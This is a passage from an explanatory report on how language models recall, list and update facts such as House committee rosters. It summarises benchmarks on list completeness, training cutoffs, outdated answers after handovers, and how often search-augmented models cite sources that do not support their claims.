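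A complete collection would list each marriage twice, once under each spouse. In *Mining the Mind*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found the matching statement for only 16% of spouses and 23% of siblings. The true gap is a little smaller, because some of the missing statements were in the collection under another form of the person's name. They then asked GPT-4.1 to supply the missing counterpart for 100 spouse statements. The model gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and made up a spouse in the rest.

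### What thinking recovers

Thinking let models built for it, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without it, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the difference between them from nine points to two.

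This is surprising, because saying where Oasis first played takes no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking makes the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck.
- The model infers the answer from other facts.
- Writing out related text helps the model retrieve the fact itself.

The first explanation doesn't fit the results, because models became more consistent when thinking. The researchers favour the third over the second, because the facts were simple and thinking helped far more with facts the models had encoded. They acknowledge that inference could produce part of this pattern, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

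Thinking might help with a roster by turning one reverse question into many direct ones. The model could go through likely members and consider which committees each sits on. This is an extrapolation, because WikiProfile contains no questions of this kind. Thinking also takes time and money, and the best models could recall 10–20% of the WikiProfile facts only by thinking, so a chatbot set to answer immediately would miss them.

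### The arithmetic of a complete list

A list can be partly right, so grading it takes more than one number. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the example of the teams that Lionel Messi has played for. Some earlier tests counted an incomplete list of his teams as entirely wrong. The usual alternative has two measures:

precision = correct names given ÷ all names given

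recall = correct names given ÷ all actual members

The second measure's name, "recall", is confusing here because a model can omit a member simply because it never stored the fact that they belong to the committee. "Coverage" is a clearer name. Researchers often combine precision and coverage into a single score, F1, which is low if either is low.

The hypothetical roster from April 2026 described earlier had 32 names, of which 25 were correct, so its precision is 25 ÷ 32, or 78%. The committee had 33 members, so the roster's coverage is 25 ÷ 33, or 76%. A model can easily maximize one measure while doing badly on the other. It would have perfect precision but 6% coverage if it named only Garbarino and Bennie Thompson, and perfect coverage but precision below 8% if it listed the entire House.

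Graders also have to decide when two names match. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark whose questions require whole sets of items as answers, accepts aliases and minor spelling differences but rejects a different entity with a similar name. A grader of the 2025 roster would need the same rule to distinguish Mark Green from Al Green.

Naming every member of a committee is much harder than naming most of them. Suppose a committee has 40 members and a model has a 98% chance of naming each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of naming all 40 is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45%. The table gives the same calculation for other reliabilities and committee sizes, from the 13 members of the Rules Committee to the 66 of Transportation and Infrastructure.

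| Chance of naming each member | All 13 | All 33 | All 40 | All 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 18% | 13% | 3% |
| 98% | 77% | 51% | 45% | 26% |
| 99% | 88% | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 94% |

To have a 95% chance of naming all 40 members, the model would need to include each one about 99.87% of the time. This calculation covers only omissions, and a perfect list must also contain no extra names.

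Assuming that the failures are independent is convenient but probably wrong. At 98% reliability per name, the model misses an average of 0.8 members of a 40-name list either way, but the chance of a complete list ranges from 20%, if no two failures fall on the same list, to 98%, if all 40 names fail together or not at all.

Real failures are likely to cluster. A model that has memorized a roster page may reproduce all of it. A training cutoff excludes every member who joined later. The names already in the answer also influence the ones that follow, so a list that starts like an earlier Congress's roster will tend to continue that way. With clustering, more than 45% of lists would be complete, but the incomplete ones would have more names missing.

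### Missing names and plausible extras

Writing a list causes errors that are separate from gaps in memory. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version, the model judged each word separately, and in the other it wrote out all the words that fit the rule. The models did much worse at listing, even though the prompt contained everything they needed. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest had an F1 of 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest had 0.77 and 0.48.

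After each name, the model either adds another or ends the list. If it stops too early, it omits a member. If it continues after running out of names it can recall, it has to guess. The names already on the list make similar ones more probable, so the guess is likely to be someone from the same party or state, or someone who sat on the committee in an earlier Congress.

Studies of other subjects have found similar errors. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 GPTKB statements that they could not verify. Of these, 32 were about a real subject but gave a wrong answer, mostly one taken from something related. One of the wrong answers named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley represented Ohio in the House in the nineteenth century, before becoming president. In *ListQA* (2026), Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran give the example of a model asked about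 the four films that won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. It named three of them and a film that had only been nominated.

Omissions are harder to notice than extra names. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and had models review them, the models detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions. After the researchers subtracted false alarms on correct lists, detection of omissions was barely distinguishable from zero. People checking a roster face the same difficulty. They can search for Thomas Hale, the invented member in the hypothetical roster, and find no such representative. But if Analilia Mejia is missing, nothing on the list prompts them to look her up. If they know the committee has 33 members, they can tell that a list of 30 is too short, but not who is missing.

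Thinking can solve the listing problem when the model has a simple rule to apply. On the word task, it reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. A committee roster has no such rule, since the House decides membership by vote.

Even if models judge membership better than they list members, asking about every member of the House in turn can still produce a flawed roster, because most House members are not on the committee. The House has 441 members, including six who cannot vote on final passage of bills, and 408 do not sit on Homeland Security. Suppose a model correctly accepts 98% of the committee's members and wrongly accepts 1% of everyone else. Its list would have about 32 real members and 4 nonmembers, a precision of 89%. When Chen and colleagues had models generate candidates and then verify them, the lists were no better than those from a single attempt.

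### How complete are lists from memory?

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are short lists taken from Wikipedia tables. About a fifth of the questions concern politics. Without thinking, the best model, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 36.5%. With thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7%. Both scores are far below the 100% that complete, correct lists would receive, even though no answer had more than ten items. Newer models have since replaced both.

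Every model did better on questions about permanently fixed facts than on those limited to a range of years. Scores were typically only one to three points lower for lists of four or more items than for lists of three. This is consistent with the arithmetic above because F1 gives partial credit, so the share of correct items can hold steady as lists grow, even while perfect lists become rarer.

When the researchers supplied the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6% to 84.7%. Thinking added only 3 to 9 points in the eight models tested with and without it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that models lack the knowledge and that reasoning cannot replace it. The experiment does not fully support the claim that models lack the knowledge, because the page helps equally whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but could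 not retrieve it. The WikiProfile results suggest that some of the missed facts were stored.

Models also omit different answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on about 1,100 questions that each have several verified answers. The model Kimi-K3 gave all the verified answers to 52.4% of the questions. Taking the best response to each question from a pool of 32 models and settings raised this to 81.2%. No model in the pool gave a complete answer to the remaining 206 questions. Comparing several chatbots' rosters could therefore expose omissions. However, the 81.2% overstates the benefit, because picking the best response requires already having the answers.

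The GPTKB collection shows more broadly what a model produces when nobody chooses the questions. In a random sample of 1,000 statements, Hu and colleagues found 75.5% true and 19.5% false, with the rest plausible but unconfirmed. Ghosh and colleagues found the highest error rate, 27.3%, in politics. They suggest that this mirrors polarized political discourse. Turnover in office seems at least as plausible a cause, since they blame changing facts for GPT-4.1's poor results in business and sport. Politician is among the most common occupations in the collection across nationalities, but that is little evidence of how well it covers any one legislature. The 75.5% figure measures precision, and measuring coverage requires a separate list of statements the model should have produced.

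For *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) built such a reference by collecting Wikipedia articles and web pages on 10,000 subjects and extracting an average of 110 facts about each. In September and October 2026, they asked 20 models to list all the facts they could about each subject in a sample of 500. Another model checked the answers against the reference, and its verdicts matched human judgments about 80% of the time.

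| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.16 |

No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts, while precision went as high as 92.8%. Part of the shortfall in coverage comes from short answers rather than missing knowledge. The prompt told models that there might be only 5 or 10 facts for a little-known subject. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 11 statements per subject at low reasoning effort and 23 at high effort. As a result, its coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. Reasoning effort made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other two models compared. Asking GPT-5.4 for more facts also raised its coverage by several points and lowered its precision.

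All three models tested on the ten kinds of subject did worst on people. GPT-5.4 covered 13.5% of the reference facts about people, with 81.6% precision, and returned nothing for 32 of the 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect deliberate abstention, possibly a side effect of safety training. But GPT-5.4 also produced 213 statements about 22 of 100 made-up subjects, so any such caution was inconsistent. If they are right, a model's answer about a member of Congress may sometimes be short because training made the model less likely to state personal facts, even ones it has stored and could produce.

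## Why does a model name people who have already left the post?

Suppose that in 2026 a chatbot without search still names Mark Green as chair of the Committee on Homeland Security. Its training cutoff may fall before July 2025, when Andrew Garbarino took over. Or it may fall a few weeks after, so that the model has barely learned the new name. The model may also have stored both names but still tend to give the older one.

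Training on newer text helps when a model hasn't learned the new officeholder's name. If it has learned both names, mentioning the date in the question may be enough.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but it is only a rough guide to what a model knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that date. The release date is a firmer limit, because a model's weights rarely change afterwards. A developer can still add newer facts through the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question.

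A model's knowledge can also become sparse well before its stated cutoff. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that first became public that month. Most models' accuracy is steady across the older months, then falls and levels off. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37% on facts from January 2025 to 27% on facts from February 2025, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

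| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge seems to date from after its stated cutoff, but the date where its knowledge ends is uncertain. When the researchers resampled the questions, most estimates of that date fell between March and June.

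Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge cutoff matched its stated date, but its accuracy started to decline with facts from October 2025, eight months earlier. The cutoff also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to June for industry news and August for economic data and policy.

Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable through February 2025 and its training data ends in July 2025. The measured drop fits the earlier date, though resampling moved the drop by several months. The last few months of training text seem to have had little effect on the model's answers. A handover during such a period is in the training data, but the model may not have learned it well enough to use it.

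*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps on general news. It tested models on 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a declared cutoff of July 2024, but its answers got much worse for events after September 2023, ten months earlier. When asked for its cutoff, it output September 2021. The cutoff Grok-4 gave, November 2023, was also too early, since its answers stayed accurate until late 2024.

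Claude Sonnet 4's rate of correct answers dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it in phases, with less text about the period in between. The pattern may partly reflect how often the model declined to answer. The prompt told models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions before the first drop, 47% between the two and 95% after the second. A drop shows when a model stops giving correct answers, which may be earlier than the end of its training data.

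### Why the older name has a head start

The longer someone holds a post, the more text accumulates about them, so more has been written about a long-serving chair like Green than about a recent successor. Later collections of web text also pick up old pages again. Pęzik and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who traced part of the lag in models' knowledge to outdated pages in web archives and to duplicates that developers had failed to remove.

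Nothing in an old article marks it as out of date. If a question doesn't specify a date, the model may be more likely to give the name that appears more often in its training text.

This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call it the frequency-recency hypothesis and test it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. A direct test would count how often each name appears in a model's training data and check whether the counts predict the model's answers.

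Quiz results offer weak support. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) found that 30 models whose weights anyone can download did better on questions about older periods than on contemporary ones. But the models were also weak on celebrities, music and films, which may explain some of the difference.

### When the model has both names

Hossain and colleagues tried to distinguish cases where a model doesn't know the new holder's name from cases where it knows the name but gives the predecessor's instead. They took 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Automatic checks confirmed that the old holder had served at least 180 days and that the successor's term began within 60 days of the end of the old holder's term.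 The researchers describe the handovers as verified because they passed these checks, but had not finished a planned audit of 200 by hand.

They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two names as answers to a question such as "Who is the head of state of France?" They repeated the comparison with a date from the newer holder's term in the question, as in "As of [date], who was the head of state of France?" If the older name is more probable without the date and the newer one is more probable with it, they call this a parametric temporal conflict.

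The researchers filtered out handovers for which the model did not seem to have learned the newer name at all. A handover passed if, when the question included the date, the model assigned the newer name's tokens (the fragments in which a model processes text) an average probability of at least about 5%. The researchers applied the test to four base models.

| Model | Handovers that passed the filter | Conflicts among those | Conflicts that a short date prefix resolved |
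|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 65% | 8.5% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% |

These conflicts show that a model can assign a higher probability to an outdated name even when it can produce the current one, but they account for only a small part of such cases. Across all 8,746 handovers, each model assigned the older name a higher probability in 53–54% of cases, and adding "As of [date]" reversed only 5–14% of those. In the rest, the newer name was probably missing or only weakly stored.

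The last column of the table also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers had selected cases in which one date cue reversed the preference. It is not surprising that a second cue, "In [year]:", usually reversed it too. The comparison with other wordings is more informative. Giving a date worked better than asking for the current, most up-to-date fact, which resolved only 15–42% of the conflicts.

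The researchers used activation patching to find out where the date takes effect. A model processes a question in a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. They ran the dated question and saved the numbers for its last token at one layer. Then they ran the undated question and pasted the saved numbers in at the same point. At the most effective layer, this one replacement made the newer name win in 72–85% of conflicts.

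The replacement worked only in the upper layers, so the date seems to change the outcome late in the process. This result doesn't show where the model stores the two names, because the numbers in the upper layers already contain much of the coming answer. In another experiment, the researchers added the same small adjustment to the model's internal numbers for every question about a given type of post. This resolved 29–62% of the conflicts, compared with 18–31% for a random adjustment of the same size.

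The researchers could not detect conflicts automatically. They trained a simple classifier to recognize conflicts from the model's internal numbers, but it scored only between 0.47 and 0.66 AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on countries, companies and teams that were not in its training data. All the success rates above therefore apply to conflicts the researchers had already identified by asking each question twice.

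The conflicts varied by model, and only six handovers produced one in all four. Heads of state had the highest rate, 7–24% before filtering, and for the three larger models the rate peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a later cutoff, also had many conflicts over changes from 2022 to 2024. This fits the idea that conflicts arise when a model has learned a change but was trained on much more text from before the change, although the models differ in too many ways for this pattern to prove it.

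All four models are small base models, and each post has a single holder. On a committee, a new member does not replace a particular person the way a new chair does. The comparison also gave the models only two names to choose from. When they wrote freely, they named the newer holder in at most 21% of the conflict cases and often gave no name at all, as when one wrote that the head of state of Sri Lanka is "the President".

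### What year does the model take it to be?

"Who chairs the committee?" is a question about the current chair, but a model has no built-in way to tell the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured in two ways which year a model treats as the current one.

One test uses verb tense to estimate a model's implied current year. After "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were". If the year is in the future, it should continue with "is", "are" or "will". The implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, it differed from the true training cutoff by an average of ten months.

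In the other test, researchers asked models directly what year it was. Answers from the base version of OLMo2-1B, a small model with a cutoff of December 2023, varied widely with the wording of the question. After instruction training, a form of post-training on example questions and answers, the model answered 2023 every time. When the researchers shifted the years in the training examples forwards or backwards, its answer shifted too.

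A chatbot can give today's date correctly and still continue some sentences as if it were the year of its training cutoff. The researchers trained a version of OLMo2-1B with a system prompt that gave the year, then tested it by stating each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current one. It repeated the year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. Among the other models tested, the share that matched ranged from under 1% to 53% and did not rise steadily with model size.

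Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked two OLMo2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, about 18 recurring facts, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics and the most recent UK prime minister. They worded the question about each fact three ways and counted an answer as current if it was right for 2023, the year of the models' cutoff.

The base models never abstained. They gave the current answer for 4% of prompts, an outdated one for 81% and an invalid one for 15%. Changes after the cutoff cannot explain the outdated answers, because answers only had to be correct for 2023.

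After instruction training, the models abstained on 54% of prompts and fabricated answers on 5%. The paper also reports 25% current answers, but does not make clear whether this is a share of all prompts or only of those the models answered. Outdated answers therefore fell to about 16% of prompts if the 25% covers all prompts, or about 30% if it covers only those answered. They were still three to six times as common as fabricated ones.

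So instruction training reduced both kinds of error, mainly by making the models abstain. The comparison is imperfect because the base models completed sentences while the instruction-trained ones answered questions. Two small models are also weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

### A whole map replaced on one day

A new Congress replaces every committee roster within a few weeks, but the studies above mostly concern posts that change hands one at a time. The closest test of a wholesale change comes from Vietnam. On 1 July 2025, the country cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units (wards) with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) turned the official tables into a Vietnamese-language benchmark.

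The reform resembles the start of a new Congress. It took effect on an exact date, official documents record the result, and the press reported the main changes weeks beforehand. Eleven provinces stayed as they were, much as some members keep their committee seats. Phan and Nguyen used these provinces as controls to check whether a model was applying the reform or just assuming that everything had changed.

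Researchers tested whether 67 models had learned about the 2025 reorganization of provinces. A model passed if it named the correct new province for at least half of the wards when the question mentioned the reorganization. At least 20 models passed. The researchers then asked those models which province an old ward is in, without mentioning the reorganization, for wards whose province had merged into one with a different name.

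Fourteen of the 20 models gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. The other six did so in 24–55%, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 52%. Some answers named both provinces, especially from Claude models, but many gave only the old one. Adding "as of" and a recent month raised six models to 100%. It helped others less. Claude Haiku 5.5 still gave only the old province in 62% of its answers, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 54%.

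These results extend Hossain and colleagues' finding from the probabilities that small base models assign to names to the answers that current chatbots give users. Thinking did not solve the problem either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named only the new province in 51% of its answers without thinking and 9% with it, though with thinking it often named both.

If a question names a district that no longer exists, the old province is a reasonable answer. Phan and Nguyen checked whether this explained the outdated answers by asking about wards in the new structure whose names had also existed before the reform. With these questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers, so the explanation is plausible for those two. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%.

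Many models had learned the reform's broad changes but not its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the successor of every abolished province, but even when the question mentioned the reform, they named the new ward only 40–65% of the time. Four others, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, named the new province for 68–84% of wards but the new ward for at most 4%. Similarly, a model could learn who chairs a committee in a new Congress long before it learns who holds the junior seats.

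Where the date appeared also mattered. With thinking off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers when the system prompt stated today's date. Putting the date in the question worked better for most models. With thinking on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province when the question included an "as of" date. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt tells the model what the current date is, while a date in the question restricts the question to that date. Similarly, van Adrichem and colleagues found that models could repeat a date from the system prompt without adjusting their verb tenses to match.

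A date cue can also lower accuracy. When given a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some wards that had kept their province in a neighbouring one, and their accuracy on unchanged wards fell by 18–21 points. The date seems to have led them to answer as if those wards had changed province.

Seven small models that did not know the reform show what happens when the new facts are missing. On questions about changed wards in merged provinces, 88–95% of their answers came from the old map and at most 1% were right. They had an old answer available and gave it, so missing data led to outdated answers rather than inventions. (Some models also fall back on the old map when a search returns both old and new pages.)

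The benchmark covers one reform in one language, and most of its results come from single runs. The researchers added the experiments on the position of the date after the first results, and many of these used only 80 questions. They did not examine the models' training data, so they cannot say why the models usually follow the old map.

### A committee roster in February 2027

In February 2027, someone asks a model who sits on the House Committee on Homeland Security. The model has a training cutoff of June 2026 and no search tool. By then the House should have appointed the committees of the 120th Congress, if it follows its 2025 timetable. The model's training data contains nothing about those appointments, or about the November 2026 election that decided which party would hold the chair, so telling it the date cannot supply the missing names.

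The model will most likely list members from the previous Congress, and the list may be outdated even for that Congress. If the model's knowledge fades as Claude Haiku 5.5's did, it will have learned the October 2025 membership better than any later one. The committee had 30 members then. By late April 2026, three of them had left and six others had joined, so a list of the October members would have contained nine errors even before the new Congress changed anything. The model could also name Mark Green, if the longer record of Green as chair outweighs the newer one of Garbarino.

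Some of the names could still be right in February 2027, because members who win re-election often return to the same committee. Those names would be right because the facts had not changed, so they would not be evidence that the model had information about the new Congress.

A chatbot whose system prompt gives the date has enough information to work out that any roster from 2026 is out of date, because a new Congress began in January 2027. It could give the old roster, label it as the 119th Congress's and add that it has been replaced. The Vietnamese results suggest that many models would miss this unless the question included the date. Even then, a model might respond to "as of February 2027" by inventing a new chair or moving members who had kept their seats.

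A model might also abstain. Pęzik and colleagues asked models about news from after each model's last measured drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, and GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%. The questions were about particular new events, such as a death or a shooting, which a model may recognize as unfamiliar. A model may be less likely to abstain when asked about a long-established committee, because nothing in the question is unfamiliar.

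A model with a cutoff in spring 2027, by contrast, would have a few months of text about the new committee and two years about the old one, so a date cue could help it choose between them. It might name the new chair correctly but fill many of the other seats with members from 2026.

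## What does a search tool change, and where can it still fail?

A search tool can give a model a roster newer than its training data, but errors can arise at every step between the question and the answer.

### From the question to a cited list

Suppose that in late April 2026 someone asks a chatbot with a search tool who sits on the House Committee on Homeland Security. The correct answer has 33 names.

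The model first has to decide whether to search or answer from memory. The usual mistake is to skip the search because the subject is familiar. An experiment in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to guess about the obscure works and abstain on the invented ones, perhaps because obscure works leave some trace in the training data. The experiment did not test decisions to search, but if those decisions depend on the same kind of recognition, a model may often skip the search when asked about a well-known committee.

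If the model does search, it can build an outdated assumption into its query. A model that assumes the year is 2024 may search for the roster of the 118th Congress. One that has Mark Green stored as chair may search for his name and get mostly pages from his time in the role. Queries are also harder to write when the question doesn't name the thing to look up. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from Google, turned questions like "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" into ones like "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". On these two-step questions, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and only 38% with it.

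The search engine then ranks the results. It can't directly check whether a roster is current, so an old page that many sites link to can rank above a new one. Rankings also differ between engines, so Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same engine, Brave Search.

Search results usually come with short extracts, and the model may answer from those or open a page. Fan and colleagues criticize an earlier automatic fact-checker for reading only the extracts, which can leave out footnotes and tables, and a roster is often a table. If the model opens a page, it may choose one for the wrong Congress, such as the archived 2021–2022 roster.

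Next the model has to extract the names. Software often cuts a long page into blocks and passes on only those that best match the question. The program that Fan and colleagues use to check claims, for example, keeps about 1,500 words. If a roster's Republicans and Democrats end up in different blocks, the model may receive only one party's members, with nothing to indicate that the list is incomplete.

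The model must also reconcile the page with what it learned in training. If the page lists Andrew Garbarino as chair but training has made the model more likely to answer Green, either name could end up in the answer. When the model writes the list, it can drop names even if all of them are in its input, as Chen and colleagues found with their word lists. Finally, it may cite a page that contains only some of the names.

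If each of these eight steps independently succeeded 97% of the time, all eight would succeed 78% of the time. Real assistants can do better because they can search again when a result is poor. The models in FACTS made three to five searches per question on average.

### The same models with and without search

Search works best on short questions with one fixed answer, like those in SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored 95.1% with web search. About 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, so there was little room for improvement. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, tests memory alone.

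Longer answers are closer to a roster because they contain many claims that can each be wrong. In August 2025, OpenAI tested several models on such answers for its *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. The tests included FActScore, which consists of requests for biographies, and LongFact, which includes questions about people and places. OpenAI measured the share of false claims both with browsing off and with it on.

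| Model | Biographies, browsing off | Biographies, browsing on | People and places, browsing off | People and places, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.1% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of both models' errors in biographies. It removed a smaller share of their errors about people and places, where they made fewer errors without browsing.

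Errors were more common on questions from ChatGPT users. OpenAI found that, with browsing on, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims in ChatGPT traffic were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures don't show how much browsing reduced errors.

HalluHard is a harder test with 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge looks up the cited sources, reads them in full where it can, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

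Fan and colleagues compared two models with and without web search. To limit costs, they used 100 opening questions in each of the first three domains and checked up to five claims per response. In programming, they used all 200 opening questions and measured the share of responses with at least one invented software package, function or similar error.

| Domain | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
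|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by about 30%. The paper's introduction puts both models' rates with search at "~30%", but that is accurate only for Claude. Each model did slightly worse with search in one domain, GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and Claude on programming, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

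Only the opening question was the same in both conditions, so the comparison is less controlled than it looks. The follow-up questions depended on each model's earlier answers, which changed when it could search. Both models are about a year old, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from an older Stanford study. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial research tools for lawyers, which retrieve cases and commentary from their makers' own databases. In 2024, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Fan and colleagues reused 200 of the study's questions and found that general-purpose models with web search failed on about a third of their claims. These figures don't show that web search is worse than a legal database, because the Stanford team graded whole answers, while HalluHard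 grades single claims and counts even a true one as a failure if its citation doesn't support it.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

HalluHard counts two kinds of citation failure separately. In a reference failure, the model cites a source that doesn't exist or gets its details wrong. In a content failure, the cited source doesn't support the claim.

Without search, models often get references wrong. On HalluHard's research questions, 28.1% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's had a bad reference. With search, those rates fell to 6.4% and 7.0%. In Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, the researcher Akari Asai says GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong offline in a test of literature reviews, which is close to Claude Opus 4.5's rate without search.

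Content failures fell less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. In total, 52.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims failed with search on. A bad reference accounted for 6.4% of claims, and the other 46.2% of claims cited a real source that did not support them. Those unsupported claims made up 88% of GPT-5.2-thinking's failures, and the share for Claude was 76%. A reader who clicks a link only to check that the page exists would miss most of these errors.

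Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The claim cites the real paper that introduced the benchmark, but according to that paper, the answers must not change over time.

They attribute part of the problem to file formats. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a search result, so the models may have described papers they had not read. Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often and GPT cited research papers more often, which probably explains much of the difference between them. The judge is also imperfect. When two people checked more than 120 claims from ten responses, the judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9% of the content verdicts, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. Errors of this size could shift the rates by several points but could not explain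 a failure rate of 50%.

Models can also misreport a document even when it is given to them. In one FACTS test, the model receives a document and is told to answer only from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%.

Whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions. All four combinations can occur in an answer about the committee in April 2026:

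| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True in April 2026** | Garbarino is the chair, cited to the current roster | Garbarino is the chair, cited to the archived roster of 2021–2022 |
| **False in April 2026** | Bennie Thompson is the chair, cited to the archived roster | Thomas Hale is a member, cited to the current roster |

HalluHard's definition of hallucination covers only the right-hand column. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat outdated information and bad search results as separate problems, so a claim that Thompson is the chair would not count as a hallucination if the model reported the archived page accurately. A low hallucination rate on this benchmark would therefore not show that a model finds current pages.

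Errors can also carry over within a conversation. Except in programming, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. If someone gets an outdated committee roster and then asks which members are Democrats, the model may reuse that list instead of searching again.

### When the page and the memory disagree

A search is most useful when the page corrects what the model has stored. But when the two conflict, the model can keep a wrong answer of its own or accept a wrong one from the page.

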